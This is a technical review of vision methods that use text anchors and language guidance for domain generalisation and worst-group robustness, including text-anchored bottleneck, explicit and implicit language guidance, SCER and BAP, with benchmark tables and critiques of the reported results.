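So far this is just the ordinary alignment loss, because t(k) · m(k) is the average cosine between the pictures of a class and their anchor. VL2V's text term is essentially the same quantity. The new step is to separate the two factors and treat each as a loss:

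- The alignment loss is −cos(t(k), m(k)), averaged over the classes in the batch. It turns the mean of each class towards its anchor.
- The compactness loss is −‖m(k)‖, averaged in the same way. It makes the mean of each class longer.

Lyou and colleagues separated them because the cosine can approach its maximum early in training, which weakens the gradients that act on the length. The full loss also includes the classification loss from zero-shot CLIP, −log p(k), which compares the feature with the anchors of all the classes:

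loss = classification loss + 0.1 · alignment loss + 1.0 · compactness loss

They chose the weights 0.1 and 1.0 with a ResNet-50 on PACS and kept them for every other dataset and network. This is stricter than usual, since many methods are retuned for each test domain.

When all feature vectors have length 1, a longer class mean makes the class more compact, because the average squared distance from the mean is 1 − ‖m(k)‖². For example, if the vectors for a photo of a dog and a sketch of a dog are 60 degrees apart, their mean has length cos 30°, or 0.87, and the average squared distance is 0.25. If they are 20 degrees apart, their mean has length cos 10°, or 0.98, and the average squared distance is 0.03. Photos and sketches of dogs share one class mean, so the loss brings them together without domain labels.

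The alignment loss alone can't do this. If the anchor lies exactly halfway between the photo and the sketch, their mean already points at it, so the alignment is perfect even though each picture is 30 degrees from the anchor.

Separating the factors also changes which arrangements have the lowest loss. Suppose that in one arrangement all the dogs sit at a single point 60 degrees from their anchor, and in another half of them are 60 degrees to one side of the anchor and half are 60 degrees to the other. The product of length and cosine is 0.5 in both cases, so the original loss is the same. With the weights above, the two separate terms add up to −1.05 for the tight group and −0.60 for the split group. The new loss is therefore much lower for the tight group, and the classification loss has to move that group to the correct anchor. This difference comes from the chosen weights, and the bottleneck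 theory doesn't require it.

### Accuracy on five datasets

Lyou and colleagues held out each domain in turn and averaged three runs. The table shows mean accuracy over VLCS, PACS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet for three starting networks.

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 64.0 | 67.3 | 75.7 |
| MIRO | 65.9 | – | 73.7 |
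| RISE | 68.3 | 71.3 | 71.5 |
| VL2V | 68.3 | 75.5 | 77.7 |
| Text-anchored bottleneck | 75.4 | 79.5 | 86.3 |

With a ResNet-50, the method leads RISE and VL2V by 7.1 points. (The five individual scores average 75.2, not 75.4, but this hardly affects the lead.) With CLIP's image encoder, it also leads the best earlier method in the comparison by 7.1 points, and its scores on TerraIncognita (75.1%) and DomainNet (75.8%) are each about 12 points above the previous best. These margins are very large for a field in which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no method more than a point better than ordinary training.

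As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public code or independent replication. The scores listed for the linear probe and MIRO on RegNetY-16GF, a larger convolutional network, match the ResNet-50 scores to the last digit on all four datasets. Two different networks would not produce eight identical scores, so this is presumably a copying error, and the reported 16.7-point lead over the linear probe on RegNetY-16GF is unreliable until the scores are corrected.

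The ImageNet ViT-B/16 column may mix results from different versions of the pretrained weights. Addepalli and colleagues reported 56.8% for a linear probe on what should be the same network, 10.5 points less than Lyou and colleagues. On PACS their probe scored 67.0%, compared with 81.5% for Lyou and colleagues. VL2V's 75.5% comes from Addepalli and colleagues' own experiments, so the 4-point lead over it could partly reflect a better starting network. RISE, however, did better in Addepalli and colleagues' experiments, where it averaged 74.0% with weight averaging, compared with 71.3% here.

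The lead nearly disappears for classes that are absent from training. In one test, the text-anchored bottleneck scored 78.8% on unseen classes, compared with 78.2% for CLIPood and 77.6% for CLIP without further training. The compactness loss may mostly help with the classes seen in training, since it is never applied to images of the others.

### The largest gain comes from a term without text

Lyou and colleagues trained the network with the classification loss alone, then added the other two terms separately and together. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 on three datasets and for the two ViT-B/16 networks on DomainNet.

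| Losses | OfficeHome, ResNet-50 | PACS, ResNet-50 | DomainNet, ResNet-50 | DomainNet, ImageNet ViT | DomainNet, CLIP ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification against the anchors | 73.4 | 92.6 | 35.5 | 52.8 | 60.3 |
| With alignment | 76.0 | 94.2 | 37.3 | 67.9 | 65.9 |
| With compactness | 78.9 | 95.8 | 57.6 | 68.7 | 75.2 |
| With both | 79.0 | 96.9 | 58.3 | 68.8 | 75.8 |

On DomainNet with a ResNet-50, adding alignment raises accuracy by 1.8 points and adding compactness raises it by 22.1. With compactness already included, alignment adds only another 0.7. Averaged over all nine combinations of these three networks and three datasets, adding compactness to the classification loss raises accuracy by 8.1 points, adding alignment instead raises it by 3.3, and adding alignment to compactness raises it by a further 0.8.

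The compactness loss needs only the labels and the feature vectors, so one could add it to a network without text anchors. Most of the improvement over the plain anchor classifier therefore comes from pulling each class's features together, not from pulling them more strongly towards the text embedding of the class name.

The text could still matter, because the classification loss uses the anchors in every row. Lyou and colleagues did not test the compactness loss with an ordinary trained classifier. They did try random anchors, and performance fell slightly on OfficeHome but a lot on DomainNet.

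The text contributes more with other networks. Lyou and colleagues repeated the ablation on OfficeHome with six more networks. Compactness alone added 2.7 points on average, and adding alignment gave another 2.4. With DINOv2, alignment alone lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 83.7% and compactness alone barely changed it (85.4%), but together they raised it to 90.2%. Only EfficientNet did better with compactness alone (76.7%) than with both terms (75.7%), contrary to their claim that the combination is best on every network.

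The 22-point gain on DomainNet partly reflects a low starting point. Training the whole ResNet-50 against the anchors reached 35.5%, less than the 41.2% from a linear probe on the same network with its weights frozen. Addepalli and colleagues got 46.4% from ordinary fine-tuning with weight averaging, so about half of the gain only brings the anchored network up to that level.

One possible reason is that the anchor classifier trains slowly with 345 classes, and the extra terms speed up training. Lyou and colleagues found that the classification loss fell lower with the two extra terms than without them. They attribute this to the removal of domain information, but easier optimisation would also lower the loss.

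The batch size makes the gain more puzzling. A class with only one picture in a batch has a mean of length 1, so the compactness loss has no effect on it. Lyou and colleagues used batches of 64 on DomainNet. If that is the total, and the classes are equally common, only about 11 pictures in each batch share a class with another picture. But DomainBed normally counts the batch size per training domain, which would give 320 pictures, about 190 of which share a class with another picture. The second reading is more plausible given the results, and it suggests that the method could depend strongly on batch size when there are many classes.

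Lyou and colleagues do not ablate a further component, the mapper. This small transformer sits between the image network and the anchors and converts image features into the text space. VL2V uses a single linear layer instead. With only the mapper and the classification loss, a ResNet-50 reaches 92.6% on PACS, 3.2 points more than the full RISE method. CLIPood, which also trains against fixed text anchors, reached 88.8% when Lyou and colleagues ran it on the same network. The difference could come from the mapper or from other training details, but not from alignment or compactness.

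### Adding CLIP's image vectors

Lyou and colleagues tested whether CLIP's image encoder does harm as a teacher by mixing its image vectors back into the training target. Accuracy fell as they added more, and it fell further for the two convolutional networks, RegNet and ResNet-50, than for the two transformers, DeiT and Swin.

This seems to contradict the VL2V ablation, in which adding the image term to the text term raised accuracy by 4.3 points. The results probably differ because VL2V's text term doesn't compare the classes with each other, so CLIP's image vectors can supply information that separates them. Lyou and colleagues' classification loss already compares the classes, so a teacher adds less to their method.

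CLIP's image vectors differ between pictures of the same class, so a network that copies them spreads each class out, while the compactness loss draws it together. Because these two targets conflict, one would expect some drop in accuracy whether or not the variation comes from spurious cues.

Huang and colleagues compared text and image targets more directly. They trained a ResNet-50 on PACS with RISE's absolute-distance term, using either the text embedding or the image embedding as the target. Text gave 89.0% and images 88.4%. With the relative-distance term, text was ahead by 0.7 points. These small margins don't suggest that image vectors do serious harm.

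Lyou and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument against image guidance. It runs as follows:

1. A picture consists of an invariant part, which determines its class, and a spurious part, such as its background. The two parts are independent.
2. The text anchor depends only on the class, so it contains no information about the spurious part. CLIP's image vector does.
3. A network that follows the image vector more closely stores more of this spurious information.
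4. Its capacity is limited, so less room remains for information about the class.
5. With less information about the class, the lowest error that any classifier could reach goes up. This follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result linking information to error.

The third step assumes something close to the conclusion. The fourth step requires a network with no spare capacity, but on PACS the class and domain together take up less than 5 bits, and a feature vector of hundreds of numbers has room for both. The last step raises only a lower bound on the error, and the actual error may be far above it.

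The independence assumed in the first step is a bigger problem, because it rules out the correlation between cue and class that makes a cue misleading. On Waterbirds, the background matches the class in 95% of the training pictures. If the two classes were equally common, knowing the class would provide 0.71 of the 1 bit needed to tell a water background from a land background. A target that depends only on the class name is therefore strongly correlated with the background.

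### The evidence that spurious information disappears

To support their explanation, Lyou and colleagues estimated the conditional information, I(Z; X | Y), with MINE, which trains a second network to estimate mutual information from samples. The estimate fell during training along with the alignment and compactness losses.

That result is less informative than it looks. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the true mutual information between a picture and its feature vector usually can't fall in a network without randomness. As long as no two pictures get exactly the same vector, each vector identifies its picture, however close the other vectors are. For the 9,991 pictures in PACS, the vector would contain 13.3 bits of information about the picture both before and after training. Lyou and colleagues treat the network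 as free of randomness in their proof.

Estimates of mutual information nevertheless go up and down. Goldfeld and colleagues found that the estimates in earlier studies were tracking how tightly pictures of the same class cluster. They also built networks with a little noise added to every layer, which makes mutual information meaningful, and found that it tracked clustering there too. The falling estimate in Lyou and colleagues' experiment therefore probably confirms that the compactness loss makes classes compact, which is what it directly optimises.

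Compactness is also not a reliable sign that a network will do well on new data. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review of such measurements, concludes that geometric clustering seems neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. Another review, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), describes a general mismatch between bottleneck theory and networks without randomness. The method may still work, but the evidence for it has to come from the accuracy figures, because the information estimate adds little.

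The visual evidence comes from t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional vectors as points on a page and tries to keep neighbours together. In the plot for the class "house" in PACS, the cartoons and sketches form one cluster with the new method and separate clusters with RISE. This is consistent with how the compactness loss should affect differences in style. But the plot covers only one class in two domains, and t-SNE can distort the distances between clusters.

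On OfficeHome, the method was right on 13.4% of the pictures where VL2V was wrong, but wrong on 7.1% where VL2V was right. Its errors in the second group include mistaking toys for a spoon. Lyou and colleagues acknowledge that fixed anchors lack the context that can help with such ambiguous objects.

*Learning a Cross-Modal Schrödinger Bridge for Visual Domain Generalization* argues that aligning image features with one fixed text anchor per class can't cope with large differences between domains. It proposes moving image features towards the text gradually through a random process.

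### New backgrounds on NICO++

The strongest evidence about backgrounds comes from a test on NICO++. Lyou and colleagues used 60 classes in six contexts (autumn, rock, dim light, grass, outdoors and water), trained on four and tested on the other two.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.5 | 90.2 |
| MIRO | 78.1 | 89.3 |
| VL2V | 82.6 | 91.8 |
| CLIPood | – | 91.5 |
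| Text-anchored bottleneck | 95.7 | 97.5 |

With a ResNet-50, the method makes a quarter as many errors as the linear probe. Water is the hardest context for both, but accuracy there rises from 76.7% to 92.9%. Lyou and colleagues attribute these results to a background being easier to separate from an object than a drawing style, which changes the object itself.

Zhang and colleagues, who made the dataset, trained a ResNet-50 on pictures from the test contexts, so it faced no unfamiliar backgrounds, and it reached about 86%. Their result is only roughly comparable, because their versions of the task have more classes and different contexts. Still, if unfamiliar backgrounds were the main problem, solving it should bring a network to about that level, not 10 points above it. Much of the gain on NICO++ is probably better recognition in general, whether from the loss, the mapper or the pretrained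 weights.

The test also lacks the kind of misleading backgrounds found in Waterbirds, because all the classes share the same six contexts. Grass, for example, doesn't indicate any particular animal, except where some combinations happen to be rare. A network that does well can classify animals against new backgrounds, but relying on the old ones would have helped it little in training.

NICO++ has a harder version, which Zhang and colleagues call the random setting. Two contexts dominate the training pictures of each class, and the dominant contexts differ between classes. Sand might appear mostly behind one animal in training and behind another in the test. Ordinary training scored 74.2% in this setting, compared with 78.0% in a similar one without the misleading link between context and class. Lyou and colleagues didn't use the random setting, although it would have tested their claim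 more directly.

Averages over a context can also hide failures. The 60 classes and six contexts make 360 groups, and *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) reports that a standard training set has up to 811 pictures in some groups and none in others. In *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024), one method averaged 85.0% on this version of the dataset but scored 35.3% on its worst group. In *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* by To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), a ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 35.0% on the worst group, and the best method scored 50.0%.

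These worst-group figures are noisy. Several are exactly 33.3% or 50.0% in all three runs, which suggests that the worst group contains only a handful of test images. Even so, the benchmark is available, and a network with 95.7% average accuracy could do very well or very badly on it. Lyou and colleagues report no worst-group accuracy on NICO++, Waterbirds or CelebA.

### How the losses would treat rare groups and wrong labels

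On Waterbirds, the bottleneck would in principle favour a network that recognises the bird over one that looks only at the background, but only weakly. The background network would send every picture with water to the "waterbird" anchor and every picture with land to the "landbird" anchor. Given the class, its feature would still carry 0.29 bits of information about the picture, because 5% of the birds are on the wrong background. The feature of a network that recognises the bird would carry no information beyond the class.

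This preference is tiny in the actual loss. If the two anchors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the mean of the waterbirds has length 0.990 in the background network and 1 in the bird network, so the compactness loss for the class differs by only 0.01. The network could also remove the difference by memorising the 56 waterbirds on land.

To and colleagues improved worst-group accuracy with nearly the opposite design. They froze a network after ordinary training, gave each class 15 learned reference points instead of one, and penalized points of the same class for being too similar. Different points can then represent different subgroups, such as birds on land and birds on water. They trained the points on held-out images without group labels, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.1% to 91.0%. On this dataset at least, a classifier can handle the rare members of a class without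 the class being compact.

The compactness loss pulls each picture towards its class mean in proportion to the sine of the angle between them, so the pull grows as the angle increases to 90 degrees. A picture 60 degrees away gets 2.5 times the pull of one 20 degrees away. The stronger pull is helpful for a correctly labelled waterbird in a forest, which A3W might have ignored.

The compactness loss is harmful when a dog is labelled "horse", because it pulls the mislabelled dog towards the other horses just as it would an unusual horse. The classification loss likewise pulls both towards the "horse" anchor. Unlike RISE and VL2V, the method has no image teacher to counteract this. The alignment loss is less of a problem, since one mislabelled image in ten barely changes the direction of a class mean.

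The wider literature gives no reason to expect the bottleneck itself to protect against label noise. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) finds that information bottleneck methods are inherently vulnerable to label noise, because the label defines which information they keep. It also proves that cleaning the labels before applying the bottleneck is not the best solution, and proposes learning separate features for the clean and noisy parts of the labels. Lyou and colleagues tested their method only with the labels as supplied, so it is not known how far its accuracy would fall if 10% or 25% of them were wrong.

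## Language guidance tested on datasets built around a misleading cue

There are no published scores for A3W or the text-anchored bottleneck on Waterbirds or CelebA, where the misleading cue is known and accuracy is reported separately for each rare group. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of using a language model on such datasets. Both improved accuracy on the rare groups, but the networks still misclassified about four in five waterbirds on land.

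### Explicit and implicit guidance

Explicit guidance uses a written description of each class. A frozen language model turns the descriptions into vectors, and training adds a penalty that compares pictures in pairs. For a batch of N pictures it is

alignment loss = (1/N²) · Σᵢⱼ [cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) − cos(t(kᵢ), t(kⱼ))]²

where zᵢ is the feature of picture i and t(kᵢ) is the vector for the description of its class. Gowda and colleagues add this to the ordinary cross-entropy with a weight λ, which is 15 on Waterbirds and CelebA. At test time they use only the image network and its classifier.

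This loss fixes only the angles between classes, whereas the methods in earlier sections pull a feature towards a particular vector. If the embeddings of the descriptions of "dog" and "horse" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the features of dogs and horses should be about 37 degrees apart, but they can lie anywhere in the feature space.

Implicit guidance uses no descriptions at all. It inserts the frozen language model between the image network and the classifier, and trains with cross-entropy alone:

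1. A linear layer turns the image features into 384 numbers, the size of one token in the language model.
2. This single token passes through the frozen transformer.
3. Another linear layer turns the output into 512 numbers for the classifier.

The language block is unlikely to work as an attention filter that picks out the relevant features, although Gowda and colleagues suggest that it does. Attention weights set how much a token takes from each token in the input, and here the input is a single token, so the weight is always 1. The block is a fixed non-linear function and can't select the bird over the forest. It may still affect what the image network learns, because the training signal passes back through it.

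The main results all use MiniLM, a small language model trained without images. CLIP's text encoder is tested only as a variant, and not on Waterbirds or tinted CIFAR-10.

### Accuracy by group

The CelebA task here reverses the usual one. The network has to tell men from women, and hair colour is the misleading cue because most blond people in the training set are women and most people who aren't blond are men. The table gives accuracy in percent.

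| Group | Ordinary training | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 95.3 | 96.9 | 96.7 |
| Landbirds on water | 40.8 | 47.6 | 46.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 77.0 | 83.5 | 86.8 |
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5 | 18.2 | 20.2 |
| Non-blond men | 94.7 | 96.3 | 97.9 |
| Blond men | 56.4 | 68.3 | 69.8 |
| Blonde women | 92.2 | 95.2 | 96.8 |
| Non-blonde women | 27.7 | 47.7 | 53.8 |

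On CelebA, the networks became less dependent on hair colour. The gap between blonde and non-blonde women shrank from 64 points to 48 with explicit guidance and 43 with implicit guidance.

On the Waterbirds dataset, language guidance seems to have made the network better at recognising waterbirds in general without making it rely much less on the background. Accuracy for waterbirds rose at least as much on water as on land, so the gap between the two backgrounds went from 64 points to 65 and 67. The gap for landbirds narrowed by only 4 to 5 points. Even the best accuracy for waterbirds on land, 20.2%, is far below the 50% expected from guessing.

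The Waterbirds figures are also inconsistent. Explicit guidance raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points, from 62.6% to 64.3%. It raised accuracy by 1.6 points for landbirds on land and by 5.6 to 6.9 points for the other groups. For the overall gain to be this small, almost the entire test set would have to be landbirds on land, and then overall accuracy would be above 90%. Some of these numbers must be wrong or come from different runs. The CelebA averages do match the group scores.

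Differences in training settings may explain part of the gains. On both datasets, the learning rate was 0.1 for ordinary training and 0.03 for explicit guidance, while implicit guidance used a different optimiser, AdamW. Gowda and colleagues tried AdamW with the other two methods on CelebA and found that it lowered the accuracy of both, so the optimiser alone doesn't explain the lead of implicit guidance. They don't report ordinary training at a learning rate of 0.03, which matters because worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds depends heavily on the training settings.

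The choice of language model made some difference. The next table gives overall accuracy on CelebA and on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. DistilRoBERTa is a larger language model, also trained without images.

| Test and method | No language | MiniLM | DistilRoBERTa | CLIP's text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, explicit | 61.3 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 70.5 |
| CelebA, implicit | 61.3 | 75.9 | 77.6 | 70.5 |
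| ImageNet-R, explicit | 10.6 | 15.0 | 14.7 | 12.6 |
| ImageNet-R, implicit | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.7 | 10.8 |

CLIP's text encoder performed worst in every row, so its joint training with images gave no advantage here. On ImageNet-R, its gain was less than half of MiniLM's.

The ImageNet-R test measures domain shift without a planted cue. The networks trained on TinyImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes. Explicit guidance with MiniLM also raised accuracy on TinyImageNet, from 58.7% to 65.6%, so part of its gain on ImageNet-R's artistic images probably reflects a better classifier overall.

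Tinted CIFAR-10 is a much harder test. In training, all the pictures of a class share one colour tint, and in testing the tints are removed or changed. Ordinary training reaches 94.8% accuracy on the untinted dataset but scored only 16.5% here. Explicit guidance scored 18.2% and implicit guidance 18.5%, while guessing would give 10%. Guidance therefore added about 2 points, which is no more than the usual variation between runs (the baseline's standard deviation was 1.8 points).

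### Reaching the target through the cue

A fixed target for each class doesn't exclude a misleading cue, because the loss depends on where a feature ends up, whatever property of the picture put it there. With the tinted pictures, a network that detects only the tint can give all the dogs one feature and all the horses another, and place the ten features at exactly the angles that the descriptions require. The alignment loss is then zero and the cross-entropy can be close to zero, although the network has learned nothing about animals. The same network could also map each tint to the text anchor for its class.

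On Waterbirds, 5% of the training birds are on the wrong background, so a network that uses only the background does pay a penalty. Suppose it gives every land picture one feature and every water picture another, with the same cosine s as the two descriptions. The cosine is wrong for pairs in which exactly one of the two birds is on its unusual background. These are 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of all pairs, and each is off by 1 − s. The alignment loss is therefore

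0.095 · (1 − s)²

If s is 0.8, this comes to 0.0038, or 0.057 after multiplying by λ = 15. The cross-entropy already penalises the same network more, because a classifier that uses only the background can't get below about 0.17 on this training set. So explicit guidance adds about a third to the penalty for ignoring the bird in this example. The network can also avoid both penalties by memorising the 240 or so exceptions.

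Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, prove a related result for ordinary training. In their model, the features of each group form a Gaussian cloud of the same shape, with covariance Σ, and the background always matches the class in training. Write Δ(core) for the difference between the average features of the two classes on the same background, and Δ(spurious) for the difference between the two backgrounds within a class. Ordinary training then produces a classifier whose weights are proportional to

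Σ⁻¹ (Δ(core) + Δ(spurious))

The training set never shows one difference without the other, so both get equal weight. A text anchor doesn't separate them either, because it is attached to the class and the background always appears with the class.

### One number from the language model

With two classes, explicit guidance takes only one number from the language model, the similarity s between the two class descriptions. The target cosine is 1 for two pictures of the same class and s for two pictures of different classes. A description of waterbirds may mention webbed feet and long bills, but it affects training only through s. Choosing s by hand could give the same loss without a language model.

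Judging from the formula, little of the gain on Waterbirds and CelebA can come from the rich meaning of the descriptions. Gowda and colleagues instead attribute the gains to semantic content. Their argument is more plausible for datasets with many classes. Explicit guidance raised accuracy by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes have 45 pairwise similarities, but by 6.9 points on TinyImageNet, whose 200 classes have 19,900.

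Their evidence comes from control experiments, which gave these results on CelebA:

| Explicit guidance with | Overall accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No language (ordinary training) | 61.3% | |
| A language model with random weights | 67.3% | +6.0 |
| Shuffled descriptions | 68.9% | +7.6 |
| Class names only | 70.0% | +8.7 |
| Full descriptions | 72.1% | +10.8 |

More than half of the gain remains when the language model has random weights and so no knowledge of language. The result for shuffled descriptions is odd, because swapping the descriptions of "man" and "woman" doesn't change the cosine between them, so the loss should be exactly the same as with the correct descriptions. If Gowda and colleagues did swap them, the 3.3-point difference must come from chance or from other training settings, and the 2.1-point advantage of full descriptions over class names could have the same cause.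 If they took descriptions from unrelated classes instead, the control changed s as well as the meaning.

This argument doesn't apply to implicit guidance, which uses no descriptions, but the controls for that method suggest the same conclusion. Accuracy on CelebA was 62.3% with the two linear layers and no language block, 70.9% with the block's pretrained weights shuffled within each layer, and 75.9% with the block intact. Shuffling destroys the language knowledge stored in the weights but keeps their sizes, and about two-thirds of the gain remained. A block with ordinary random weights did worse than no block (57.4%), and its accuracy varied widely between runs, so the scale of the weights may matter a great deal.

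### Methods designed for worst-group accuracy

Several methods score far higher on Waterbirds than Gowda and colleagues' method, but they start from much stronger networks. Gowda and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and mention no pretrained image weights. Their low scores are consistent with training from scratch, and their parameter counts match a version of the network for small images, perhaps only 32 pixels wide. Park and colleagues used a pretrained ResNet-50. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) starts from CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder, with weights trained on about two billion web images.

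The methods also use different information. GroupDRO and SCER, the method of Park and colleagues, need a background label for every training picture. BAP (Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training), from Zaazou and Thomas, needs an outline of each bird. Park and colleagues used the standard split of 4,795 training and 5,794 test pictures, but Gowda and colleagues don't give the sizes of theirs. The CelebA scores can't be compared, because Park and colleagues predict hair colour, with gender as the cue.

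| Method | Image network | Extra information | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Gowda) | ResNet-18 | None | 12.5% |
| Explicit guidance | ResNet-18 | Class descriptions | 18.2% |
| Implicit guidance | ResNet-18 | Frozen language block | 20.2% |
| Ordinary training (Park) | ResNet-50, pretrained | None in training | 69.1% |
| GroupDRO | ResNet-50, pretrained | Group labels | 78.6% |
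| SCER | ResNet-50, pretrained | Group labels | 91.2% |
| Linear probe | CLIP ViT-B/16 | None | 61.6% |
| BAP, then a linear probe | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Bird outlines, new backgrounds | 92.1% |

The two versions of ordinary training differ by 57 points, while language guidance added at most 8. Better starting weights, a larger network and probably larger images contribute to that difference. It is still unknown what language guidance would add to a pretrained network on Waterbirds. On CelebA, a single run with a ResNet-50 gave gains of 10.6 and 12.7 points, similar to those with the ResNet-18.

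SCER adds a term to GroupDRO that acts directly on the cue. Let S be the change in the classifier's score when the background changes and the class stays the same, and C the change when the class changes and the background stays the same, both in standard deviations of the score. In the Gaussian model, the error on birds with the wrong background is

error = Φ((S − C)/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With S = 2 and C = 3 the error is 31%, and with S = 0 it falls to 7%. SCER estimates both quantities from the average feature of each group, then penalises S and rewards C. It can do this only because the group labels identify which differences are due to the background. Class names don't provide that information.

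SCER's lead over GroupDRO is less certain than it appears in the table. Other published results for GroupDRO on Waterbirds with a ResNet-50 reach 91.4%, which would eliminate that lead.

Park and colleagues also tested a misleading cue together with label noise, which Gowda and colleagues did not. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the class in 95% of the training set, and made a quarter of the labels wrong. Worst-group accuracy was 10.1% for ordinary training, 70.7% for GroupDRO and 72.8% for SCER. If the test labels contain the same errors, both methods are close to the highest score to expect, about 75%. When one group was removed from training, SCER scored 59.6% and GroupDRO 44.1%.

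### Changing the background while the target stays fixed

BAP uses fixed anchors too, but it computes them from images and gives each individual bird its own:

1. Cut out a bird and paste it onto ten random backgrounds.
2. Encode these pictures with the original CLIP image encoder and average the vectors. The normalised average is the bird's anchor.
3. Paste the same bird onto new random backgrounds, and train the image encoder to send all of them to the anchor.
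4. Freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on Waterbirds.

The averaging assumes that an image vector is roughly the sum of an object part and a background part. Averaged over many random backgrounds, the background part approaches the same constant for every bird. Zaazou and Thomas tested the assumption on 300,000 pasted scenes. The cosine between a scene's vector and the sum of the vectors for its two parts averaged 0.82 for CLIP and 0.66 for DINOv2. CLIP's image vectors all point in broadly similar directions, which raises this cosine for any pair, so the 0.82 probably overstates how cleanly the parts separate.

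The main difference from a text anchor is in step 3, where the background changes but the target stays the same, so a network that relies on the background can't reach the anchor. The table shows worst-group accuracy when the background matches the class in 95% or all of the Waterbirds training pictures.

| Training before the linear probe | 95% match | 100% match |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 61.6% | 24.5% |
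| Same pasted pictures, cross-entropy on class labels | 82.7% | 71.4% |
| BAP | 92.1% | 91.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from the random backgrounds, since ordinary cross-entropy on the same pictures accounts for 21 of the 31 points in one column and 47 of the 67 in the other. How much the anchors add depends on the starting weights. With OpenAI's original CLIP weights, cross-entropy reached 87.4% at a 100% match, less than 4 points below BAP.

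Zaazou and Thomas left every validation and test bird out of their pasted pictures. The three Waterbirds splits together contain all 11,788 pictures in the original bird dataset, so the pasted birds must come from the training set. The score at a 100% match therefore comes from an encoder that has already seen the training waterbirds on land, even though the linear classifier's training set has no such pictures.

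Zaazou and Thomas then replaced all the anchors with two random vectors at right angles, one for waterbirds and one for landbirds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 90.2%, so meaningless targets were enough to suppress the background, as long as the background varied at random during training.

The random targets failed on real photographs from CounterAnimal, with worst-group accuracies of 11.7% for telling bulbuls from bramblings and 7.1% for telling ptarmigans from prairie chickens. Zaazou and Thomas conclude that meaningful anchors are necessary for transfer to new data. But all four species are landbirds, and training had pulled every landbird towards the same vector, so the network had been trained to remove the differences between them. Two text anchors, one for each class, could cause the same problem.

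BAP also has drawbacks. It works only if one can cut the cue out of the picture, so it can't handle a cue such as hair colour. The trained encoder largely lost its ability to recognise scenes. With text anchors as the classifier, accuracy on pictures of the ocean fell from 81% to 1%. The improvement on birds lasts only while the encoder stays frozen. Worst-group accuracy dropped sharply when Zaazou and Thomas unfroze the encoder and continued training it on the biased Waterbirds pictures with cross-entropy.

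## What else could explain the gains

Networks trained with text anchors usually differ from their baselines in several ways, and some of these differences could raise accuracy even if the class names meant nothing. Any fixed class vector might help, whatever its direction. Averaging a network's weights, which requires no text, also improves accuracy on new domains. Some researchers tune their settings on images from the test domain, and the pretraining data may already have included the image styles used in the test.

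### Random and learned anchors in the bottleneck method

Lyou and colleagues, whose bottleneck method pulls each class together around a fixed text anchor, also tried random vectors as anchors. With a ResNet-50 on OfficeHome, they got 76.6% with random anchors and 79.0% with CLIP text anchors. VL2V, the best earlier method in their comparison, scored 74.4%, so random anchors kept about half of the lead. On PACS, random anchors scored 95.5%, text anchors 96.9% and RISE 89.4%, so random anchors kept about four-fifths of the lead over RISE.

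Anchors from language models trained without images do as well as CLIP's. On OfficeHome, MiniLM reached 79.1% and MPNet 78.7%. MiniLM and CLIP also differ in which classes they place close together. For "fork", the closest class name is "pen" in CLIP and "spoon" in MiniLM. For "helmet", the closest names are "kettle" and "bucket" in CLIP, and "backpack" and "glasses" in MiniLM. If the exact similarities between class names were important on this dataset, the MiniLM and CLIP results would probably differ by more than 0.1 points.

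Longer descriptions didn't help either. On average across four datasets, the plain "a photo of a …" scored 79.4%, AI-written descriptions of each object's shape and function scored 79.1%, and descriptions based on word meanings and categories scored 77.4%.

The next table shows how the result depends on the training loss and on whether the anchors can change during training. The contrastive loss compares an image with every class anchor, while the L2 loss measures only its distance to the correct one.

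| Dataset and loss | Random, trainable | Random, fixed | CLIP text, trainable | CLIP text, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, contrastive | 71.4 | 73.4 | 74.6 | 73.4 |
| OfficeHome, L2 | 13.4 | 11.9 | 68.3 | 68.4 |
| OfficeHome, bottleneck | 75.2 | 76.6 | 77.2 | 79.0 |
| PACS, contrastive | 93.7 | 94.8 | 94.6 | 94.9 |
| PACS, L2 | 92.3 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
| PACS, bottleneck | 83.4 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 96.9 |

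With the contrastive loss, fixed random anchors and fixed text anchors perform almost equally well on both datasets. Text anchors do better only with the bottleneck losses, by 2.4 and 1.4 points, and with the L2 loss on OfficeHome, where training towards random anchors evidently failed.

Freezing the anchors always helps with the bottleneck losses, usually by 1 to 2 points, but has mixed effects with the other two losses. Lyou and colleagues think trainable anchors do worse because they absorb information about the training domains. A simpler possibility is that a trainable anchor can move toward the image features of its class, which lowers the alignment loss without improving those features.

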